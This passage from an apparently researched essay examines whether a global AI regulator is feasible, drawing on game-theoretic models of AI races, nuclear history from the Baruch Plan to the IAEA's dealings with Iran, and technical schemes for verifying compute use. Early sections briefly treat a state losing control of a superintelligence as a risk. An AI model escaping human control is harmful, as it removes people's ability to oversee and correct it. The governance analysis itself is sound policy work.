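Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is this kind of trust problem. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The state building it might also lose control of it. Even a successful project could give its controllers enough power to end democracy at home. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and enforcement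 would seldom be needed.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly argues that building trust between AI companies reduces the problem, and that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt.

Whether a state should expect a payoff of 8 or 4 from going fast alone depends partly on how likely it is to lose control of its AI. Suppose the payoff is 8 if all goes well and −12 if the state loses control. If the chance of losing control is 20%, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4. At 15% it is 5, the same as from mutual care. A state therefore gains by racing against a careful rival only if the chance is below 15%.

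This simple sum leaves out the harm to the other state, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes. That model assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. One case has two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper plots. The model's formulas then imply that both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause becomes easier to sustain.

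Both governments have to see the danger. If one puts the chance of losing control at 20% and the other at 5%, the second still gains by racing alone. The first will expect that and race too. So the outcome depends mostly on how risky the less worried government thinks racing is, how much it expects the winner to gain, and whether the two can observe each other. A large gap in ability can also make a joint pause harder, because the leader may be willing to pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

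Danger alone does not make a country hold back, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20% chance of building one if America does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the superintelligence. It would need better evidence about China to stop.

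An international body without regulatory powers could supply that evidence, as could satellites or national intelligence agencies. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. They acknowledge that smaller or scattered training sites would be harder to find, and that states often reject arms control because monitoring would expose other secrets. If the states' problem is one of trust, the case for an international monitor remains fairly strong, but the case for an international body with power to punish is much weaker.

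### Could existing bodies share the work?

Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex instead of a single regulator. They divide the work into assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. Different groups of countries could take on different parts. The UN might encourage nearly every government to accept some basic principles, while a few like-minded countries adopt stricter standards and invite others to join later. Governments could start much of this without a treaty, which might take years to negotiate and ratify.

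By 2024, some existing international agencies had begun working on AI in their own fields. The World Health Organization was working on standards for AI in health, and the IAEA was studying uses of AI in nuclear power and verification. Klein and Patrick suggest that ICAO could do the same for aviation. An agency that already understands aircraft is better placed to judge an AI autopilot than a new agency that understands only AI.

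In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil makes a similar case for new programmes inside existing UN agencies. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition raises human rights problems, and poor countries' access to AI is a question of economic development. Nabil doubts that one agency could handle all three. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but they do not agree about the long-term dangers of AI, so a global agency might be unable to settle what it should prevent.

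Nabil's main example counts against his own plan as well as against a global regulator. In October 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution stressing the need to understand and address the challenges of autonomous weapons. Although it was not binding, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. If governments cannot agree on that, they would struggle to agree on a powerful AI agency. But autonomous weapons are also the sort of specific problem that Nabil wants existing institutions to handle. He answers that the UN should begin with less divisive civilian work and voluntary guidance, which would leave the most contentious dangers for later.

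Dividing the work by sector makes more sense for uses of AI than for frontier models themselves. The World Health Organization can set standards for a program that diagnoses cancer, but it has no particular claim to oversee the training of a model that can also write malware. Klein and Patrick accept that some functions may need entirely new institutions, and they warn that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work, and let governments choose whichever forum suits them. They cite cyberspace as a cautionary tale, where disagreement among the major powers has left governance extremely fragmented.

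Their case also depends partly on what governments will accept. They think a robust global scheme based on international law is a long way off, but they still want some way to verify that countries follow agreed standards. Nabil also concedes that some problems may eventually require new institutions. Both works provide stronger evidence that a single regulator is unlikely soon than that the world could safely do without one.

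A serious failure caused by gaps in institutions' responsibilities would weaken the case for this approach, for example if several bodies knew about a dangerous model but none had the authority to act. The case would also be weaker if governments routinely chose whichever body had the least demanding requirements.

### Could a global regulator do harm?

Amodei, who now wants binding rules, thought in 2023 and 2024 that it was too early for them because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He says Anthropic had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the effort will very likely go to items that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy quickly, but a legislature takes longer to change a law,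 and a treaty that needs the consent of nearly 200 governments could take longer still.

A single regulator would also make mistakes harder to notice. If one country bans a useful medical model and its neighbour allows it, doctors can compare the results, which they couldn't do under a global ban. Amodei notes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European approval, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. An equally cautious global AI regulator could keep a good model from everyone.

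This argument works best for local mistakes that people can correct. If one country allows a model that helps someone start a pandemic, its neighbours cannot treat the result as an experiment, because the disease could spread to them too.

Waiting is also risky. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is a reason both to distrust early rules and not to wait for certainty. By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers had arrived and policymakers were at least a year behind. The shift from "too early" to "late" took only about two years, less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

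Governments could make global rules easier to update by putting only the aims in a treaty and letting a technical body revise the tests and thresholds. Anthropic's leaked bill takes the opposite approach. As Hashim points out, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But an agency that can easily change its rules can also abuse that power. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. Governments designing a global regulator would face the same choice, and companies would have fewer places to go if the regulator treated them unfairly.

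Amodei expects that coordinating safety rules between countries would also lighten the burden on companies, which could then meet compatible standards instead of conflicting ones.

The EU's new powers will provide some evidence about which effect is larger. If models reach Europeans many months late and European rules prevent no accidents, people who fear a global regulator will have a strong example. If the Commission keeps its tests up to date and delays stay short, those people will need to explain why an international body could not do the same.

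## The historical record of international nuclear bodies

The European Union is a group of allies, so even a successful European regulator would be weak evidence that rivals such as the United States and China could share one. Nuclear history is better evidence, because governments that feared one another tried several times to put a dangerous technology under international control. Most of them eventually let foreign inspectors check that nuclear material was not being diverted to weapons, but they never gave an international body authority over the safety of their reactors.

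### The Baruch Plan

Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States formally proposed an international body more powerful than almost anything now suggested for AI. The proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They did not think inspections alone could stop countries from building bombs, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a weapon. It would license and inspect the civilian reactors that countries kept. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

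Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would stay. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the number of nuclear weapons had passed 10,000.

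Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start, after which the United States could still walk away.

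Inspection was itself a problem, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb project would also have learned where to attack the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much, either. Many American officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe and would be the only country with one for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries might need only four years. After August 1945, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign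 inspectors in.

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which critics such as Dean Acheson considered irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, since its members could abolish vetoes and still have no penalty they were willing to impose on the United States or China.

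Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have rescued the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor. More hopefully, they also conclude that a proposal that would normally sound naive can become official policy within months if the technology is frightening enough. Supporters of a strong AI regulator can fairly cite this, but people in 1946 had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities.

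### The bargain behind the IAEA

The next plan was much less demanding, since countries would not have to hand over their mines or bombs. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Eighty-one nations approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), and the agency began work the following year. Its role was to promote nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons.

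The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection a general duty for countries without nuclear weapons. They promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The IAEA inspects only particular facilities and materials there, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes.

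The treaty therefore gave up the 1946 aim that no country would have its own bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on it because each kept its own weapons and both wanted to stop others from getting them. A similar bargain for AI would let the leading countries keep their frontier models and restrict everyone else, but it would do nothing about a race between the leaders.

Offering technology as a reward is also risky. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) consider what AI governance could learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology, and they cite two studies of nuclear assistance. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, particularly if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for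 the IAEA's own help with the nuclear fuel cycle. Countries that wanted a bomb may have been more likely to ask for help, so the studies do not establish how much the aid itself contributed. Still, an AI agency that rewarded its members with powerful models would run the same risk of spreading the abilities it was supposed to contain.

### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of uranium in a large plant, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material would be serious. It uses the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figures allow for material lost in processing. For example, the significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg,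 while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

The agency also sets itself a deadline for noticing a loss. This depends roughly on how long a country would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb, on the assumption that it has already built the necessary plants and tested everything else. The usual goals are:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time in which to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
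| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months in used fuel |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These numbers are fairly stable because they depend on physics. A country needs about as much plutonium for a simple bomb today as it did in 1970. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its compute threshold as algorithms improved, and each reduction would bring more companies and data centres under its oversight.

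### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The main weakness of the early safeguards, exposed by Iraq, was that inspectors checked only what a country had declared. During the 1980s they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found its declared uranium in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to let them go anywhere and to surrender its weapons equipment for destruction. The IAEA and a special UN commission then dismantled the programme. For those few years Iraq was subject to something like a real international regulator, which was possible only because Iraq had lost a war and the Council was united.

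The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors see more. A country that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make certain equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared buildings at a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice, and take samples elsewhere to look for secret work. According to the IAEA, at least 136 countries, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, have brought a protocol into force.

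In 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the American government by telling the Security Council that the agency's inspectors had found no nuclear weapons in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, see this as proof of the agency's independence. The inspectors were right, but their finding did not stop the United States from invading.

Inspectors detected North Korea's violations early, but enforcement failed. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and within months the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to visit two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium plants for eight years. When the deal broke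 down, North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. The Council adopted its first broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

In Iran, the process has taken more than twenty years. The IAEA began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work in 2002, and its board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, as Kerr (2012) records in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The process was slow even though the agency's statute makes reporting sound automatic. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the word "shall" applies to the inspectors, the director general and the board in turn. In practice, people at each stage have to decide whether a violation is serious enough to report. Most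 violations appear only in the agency's annual safeguards report, if at all.

The Council had adopted six resolutions on Iran by 2010, demanding among other things that it stop enriching uranium. Iran ignored most of the demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). But sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. Wasil takes this as a warning that an agreement depends on the political leaders of its most powerful members, however well the verification works.

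On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where that plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

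The agency's last figure for Iran's most sensitive stockpile was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since the bombing. The Bushehr power plant is the only Iranian site they have inspected since then, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the stockpile, meaning the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera footage that inspectors use to track where material has been (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

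Iran's reasons for refusing inspections resemble those the Soviet Union gave in 1946. It says talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also stressed the need to keep the agency's information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the Iranian programme. Iran's fear is reasonable, since two countries have just bombed its nuclear sites, though it is also a convenient excuse if the government is hiding something. An AI inspectorate that knew the location and layout of every large data centre would raise similar fears.

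The board took another fifteen months to refer Iran to the Security Council for the June 2025 breach. The September 2026 vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China were among those opposed (The Express Tribune, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) described the move as largely symbolic, since both countries can veto sanctions.

Syria got similar protection. The IAEA did not learn that Syria was secretly building a reactor until after Israel destroyed it in 2007. The agency's board referred Syria to the Council in 2011, and the Council did nothing. The organisation that inspects for chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia blocked harsher measures, as Wasil recounts.

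International inspections worked in South Africa, whose government wanted them to succeed. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then compared its operating records with its remaining uranium and found its account credible. The agency helped convince other countries that South Africa had disarmed, though it had not persuaded South Africa to do so. If the United States and China both wanted to slow AI development, an AI inspectorate could likewise help each believe that the other had slowed down.

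### What governments did after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl accident did not lead to a global nuclear safety regulator, which suggests that a terrible accident is not enough to create one. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, and contaminated much of Europe. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

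Governments quickly addressed the silence about the accident, which had angered them most, and by September they had adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and the other helps countries request and offer emergency assistance. Both apply after an accident has happened and include no rules on how to design or run a reactor.

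In 1989 the companies and state bodies that operate reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow, modelled on the American industry's INPO. Teams of engineers from other operators visit a plant, watch the staff at work and report on what should improve. The reports are confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from checking whether the plant acted on them. WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. But it brought Soviet and Western operators into one organisation before the Cold War had ended, and nearly all the world's nuclear operators now belong. Rival AI companies might likewise find it easier than their governments to share information about accidents.

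Countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl explosion. Its members committed to general safety principles instead of detailed standards. They review each other's compliance, but the convention sets no penalties for violations.

The European Union and Western governments got some dangerous reactors closed by offering the countries that ran them something they wanted, which the IAEA did not have. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to shut down old Soviet-designed units as a condition of joining the European Union. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, after Western governments promised money for the closure and for replacement energy. These cases give some support to AI proposals that would make access to markets or chips depend on good regulation, although the countries concerned were much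 weaker than the United States or China.

Governments had another chance to strengthen international oversight after March 11, 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, suggested that the agency organise safety reviews of randomly chosen plants, covering about a tenth of the world's reactors over three years. Governments agreed only to encourage one another to invite reviewers.

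Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to be designed to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and operators to look for improvements to old plants with the same aim. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and could leave members under different rules. Upgrading old reactors would also have been expensive. A conference in February 2015 failed to agree on the amendment and instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. The European Union had written a comparable requirement into its law the year before.

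The most important institutional change came in Japan. Its old regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion among the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. Yet Japan had long belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires members to separate regulation from promotion. IAEA experts reviewed the old regulator in 2007, judged it effectively independent, and suggested only that the law make this clearer. They had examined the weakness that the inquiry later blamed, but did not treat it as urgent.

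Governments had several reasons to keep control of reactor safety. Closing a plant can cause power cuts and raise electricity bills, and ministers did not want foreigners making that decision. Reactor designs differ, so detailed common rules would have suited some countries' industries better than others'. Many governments also thought divided responsibility was dangerous, because an operator might assume an international inspector had checked something when nobody had.

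Governments could also tolerate one another's independence more easily over reactor safety than over weapons. Countries want proof that their neighbours aren't secretly building a bomb, because a bomb would give those neighbours power over them. Running a shoddy reactor gains a country little, and that country usually suffers the worst of an accident. Advanced AI combines the two cases, because a developer that neglects safety may get ahead of its rivals, and the damage from its mistake may fall mostly on other people. Governments would therefore have more reason to inspect one another's AI safety than they had with reactors, but also more reason to refuse inspection.

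### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's call for an AI body like the IAEA drew quick criticism from people familiar with the agency. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that countries act together only once they can define a threat and agree that it is credible. Everyone could see how nuclear weapons might destroy the world, but nobody had yet established how AI would. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complained that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation.

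Belfield replies that the main governments already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. Where they are unsure, tests can supply evidence, for example by measuring how much a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. This answers part of Stewart's objection well, and the evidence on hacking is far stronger now than in 2023. But agreement about the danger was not enough in 1946, when American and Soviet leaders both knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city and still could not agree on who should give up an advantage first.

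Other critics object that inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. Belfield agrees about finished models but says that training can be inspected, because it needs expensive equipment and enormous amounts of electricity. Backovsky and Bryson similarly point out that all computing takes up space and uses energy. Whether inspectors could track chips as they track uranium is a technical question, but even perfect tracking would not fully control AI after training. Someone who steals a trained model can run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to create it, whereas someone who steals the design of a bomb still has to find 25 kg of uranium-235. RSIS adds that criminals could misuse AI from any ordinary office.

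The bluntest criticism of the agency is Watson's title, *IAEA for AI? That Model Has Already Failed*. Belfield disagrees, saying that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. North Korea provides some evidence for both views. Inspectors caught it cheating within months, so the agency succeeded at detection, but North Korea has nuclear weapons today, so the system as a whole failed to stop it from getting them.

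Belfield's defence has a different weakness. The proposed AI agency would mainly check whether countries met standards for developing AI safely and securely. Belfield compares this to the IAEA's monitoring of safety at nuclear plants, but the IAEA reviews safety mostly by invitation. A good record in catching missing plutonium therefore lends limited support to an international body that would judge the safety of AI models. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the closer precedent. Belfield's plan to withhold chips would give the AI agency much more leverage than that convention has, so the agency's prospects depend more on the chip-producing countries than on anything copied from the IAEA.

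Wasil makes a more modest case for such an agency, arguing that compliance with any treaty rises and falls and that an AI agreement might not have to last forever. It would need to hold until researchers learn how to build very powerful systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The Iran deal held for less than three years before the United States left, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years, with one withdrawal.

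### How much a few cases can establish

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. It is unclear how much the IAEA contributed to this, because there is no comparable period without inspectors. Other factors also kept the number down: many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave up their programmes under American pressure. In September 2025 the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, was still warning that there could be 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries, as some governments that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty debated whether to build weapons.

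The known cases are also a biased sample. By 2022 the agency had formally found only six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That list would not include a government that decided against a secret programme because inspectors might find it, or one that cheated and was never caught. It therefore cannot show how often inspection deters cheating or fails to detect it.

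Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. Well over a hundred countries have let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites, so it is wrong to say that countries will never do so. Neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima produced a global regulator, and anyone who expects a sufficiently bad accident to produce one has to explain why. But a counterexample does not show how likely a global AI regulator is. An AI disaster that began in one country and did most of its damage in others could push governments harder than either nuclear accident did.

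Cases are also useful for learning why people made their choices. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend learning more from the decisions people made during the Baruch Plan negotiations than from the final failure. Their account is fuller on the American side because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions. One reason this method can uncover is the fear that inspectors would help an enemy choose targets. This fear mattered to Stalin's government in 1946 and to Iran's in 2026. These were very different states facing different inspectors, so the fear is probably not specific to either case.

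The enforcement failures in North Korea, Syria and Iran provide less evidence than three independent cases would, because in each the IAEA had to rely on the UN Security Council, where the same five countries hold vetoes. Together they are strong evidence against giving an AI regulator's enforcement to the Council, but much weaker evidence about a regulator whose penalties came from elsewhere, such as the countries that make the chips.

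## Technical studies of whether AI rules could be verified

Laboratory analysis of plutonium traces exposed North Korea's false declaration. A banned training run would leave no similar traces, and afterwards the chips would look the same as if they had spent three months forecasting the weather. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to know both where the chips are and what they have been computing.

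Researchers have designed many ways to verify compliance with AI rules, but have built and tested only a few. Two long studies from July 2025 cover most of the designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) draws on the literature and informal discussions across several fields. The policy researcher Miles Brundage co-wrote both, so they are not fully independent.

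### Why inspectors would track chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Harack and colleagues consider computing power the easiest of the three to control because it depends on chips, which someone has to make, ship and install, whereas anyone with access to data or algorithms can copy them. Inspectors could learn little from electricity use alone, because electricity has so many other uses.

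Few firms make advanced chips, so governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory. Belfield would start with unique serial numbers and a registry, then add random audits of the chips' locations, and only later rely on security features inside the chips. The limited supply also helps inspectors, because a chip running permitted work cannot run anything else at the same time.

Uranium and plutonium are easier to police than AI chips in some ways. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that they are rare and radioactive, and that getting them in weapon-usable form is the hardest part of building a bomb. Both also leave particles that inspectors can detect, which chips do not. Bomb-grade uranium is also physically different from reactor fuel, whereas the same chip can train both banned and permitted models.

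### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues adapt the IAEA's practice of checking what countries declare. They limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of top-grade chips for several months, and inspectors would need to confirm four things:

- The developer did the computing it declared.
- That computing followed the rules.
- The developer's known data centres did no other large-scale computing.
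- The developer has no large hidden data centres.

A cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to check. If inspectors caught 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheat would hide a data centre. The effective detection rate would then be 20%, below the 30% needed to deter cheating in the earlier two-state example.

This is why designers want several methods for each item. Two methods that each caught 20% of hidden data centres would catch 36% between them if they failed independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise argues that methods with serious gaps could work well together.

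The value of checking that computing followed the rules depends on the quality of the rules. If a treaty required a poor test for dangerous abilities, a model could still be dangerous after inspectors confirmed that it had passed. Baker and colleagues treat writing good tests as a separate unsolved problem.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers, and each could in principle cover all four items. The times below come mainly from Harack and colleagues and assume a serious effort.

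| Layer | What it checks | How mature it is | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs, data and models a chip ran | Some chips have basic versions, which experts could probably break | Several years for new features to reach enough chips |
| Devices on network links | Whether data moving between chips fits the declared work | Mostly designs; the strongest version needs new networking hardware | Perhaps several months for simple devices; uncertain at full scale |
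| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips did more computing than declared | Sensors exist, but methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete | Perhaps several months for the devices, longer for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four items | Long in use in other fields | Short |
| Interviews with staff | Any of the four items | Long in use in arms control | Short |
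| National intelligence | Any of the four items, including hidden sites | Already operating | None for countries with capable agencies |

Features built into chips would reveal the most. With "secure boot", a chip starts only if it has an approved version of its system software, and that software could keep a signed record of everything the chip runs. "Confidential computing" creates a protected area where a program can use two parties' data without showing either party the other's. An inspector could then test a secret model with secret questions, and both sides would see only the result.

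Parts of AI verification already work. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Developers have also released a limited tool that certifies how a model was trained. But everyone in the pilot wanted it to succeed, whereas a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to tamper with them.

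Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand this. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such protections. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after making the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Neither China nor the United States would readily trust security features designed in the other country.

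Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties because both sides could examine them, and factories could make them with older, simpler technology than AI chips require. A device on a network link would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare that sample with the declared work.

Power meters would help inspectors check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all its computing. Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips and declares work that needs 20,000, but the meters show all 30,000 running hard. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the other 10,000 could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The meters would not show what the undeclared computing was for, but inspectors would know to ask about it.

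These estimates will always have some error. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error is 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing.

To check that a developer trained a model as it said, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training on chips they trust. If 5% of the record is false, repeating 60 pieces gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For a run divided into 10,000 equal pieces, that would take only 0.6% of the original computing. But chips can give slightly different results each time, so an honest record may not match exactly. Researchers also lack complete tests for records designed to deceive inspectors.

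Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to prove that a computation was done correctly without exposing its data. They would be more exact, but Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a model's output this way took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing it.

The remaining layers depend on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Any of these people might report a violation, especially if they could see what their employer had declared and regularly met inspectors in person. Relying on informants would work less well in a country that punishes them, or for a project with a small, carefully vetted staff. As AI takes over more engineering work, there will also be fewer people who could witness a violation.

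Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without strong agencies could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. Those countries would have to trust that the two governments had not agreed to overlook something.

### Protecting the secrets of the inspected

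A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may have cost a company billions of dollars, and a thief could copy them in one visit. Governments will also use AI for military and intelligence work. Harack and colleagues see the conflict between opening AI systems to verification and keeping them secure as the main political obstacle to some agreements.

One proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. While a developer trained a model, its hardware would produce short codes that identify the data and program without revealing them. The developer would later send the data and program to the neutral centre, which would use the codes to check whether they were the originals. The inspectors' secret tests would run there, and only the results would leave the building. Designers still have to work out how the centre could resist spying by its own members, who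 would include some of the world's best hackers.

Nuclear inspectors faced a simpler version of the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed teams of 30 monitors beside some of each other's missile factories to check large items leaving the site, without going inside. A similar team at a data centre could make sure no chips went missing without seeing any software. But it would not learn what the chips were computing, so it could not replace the neutral centre.

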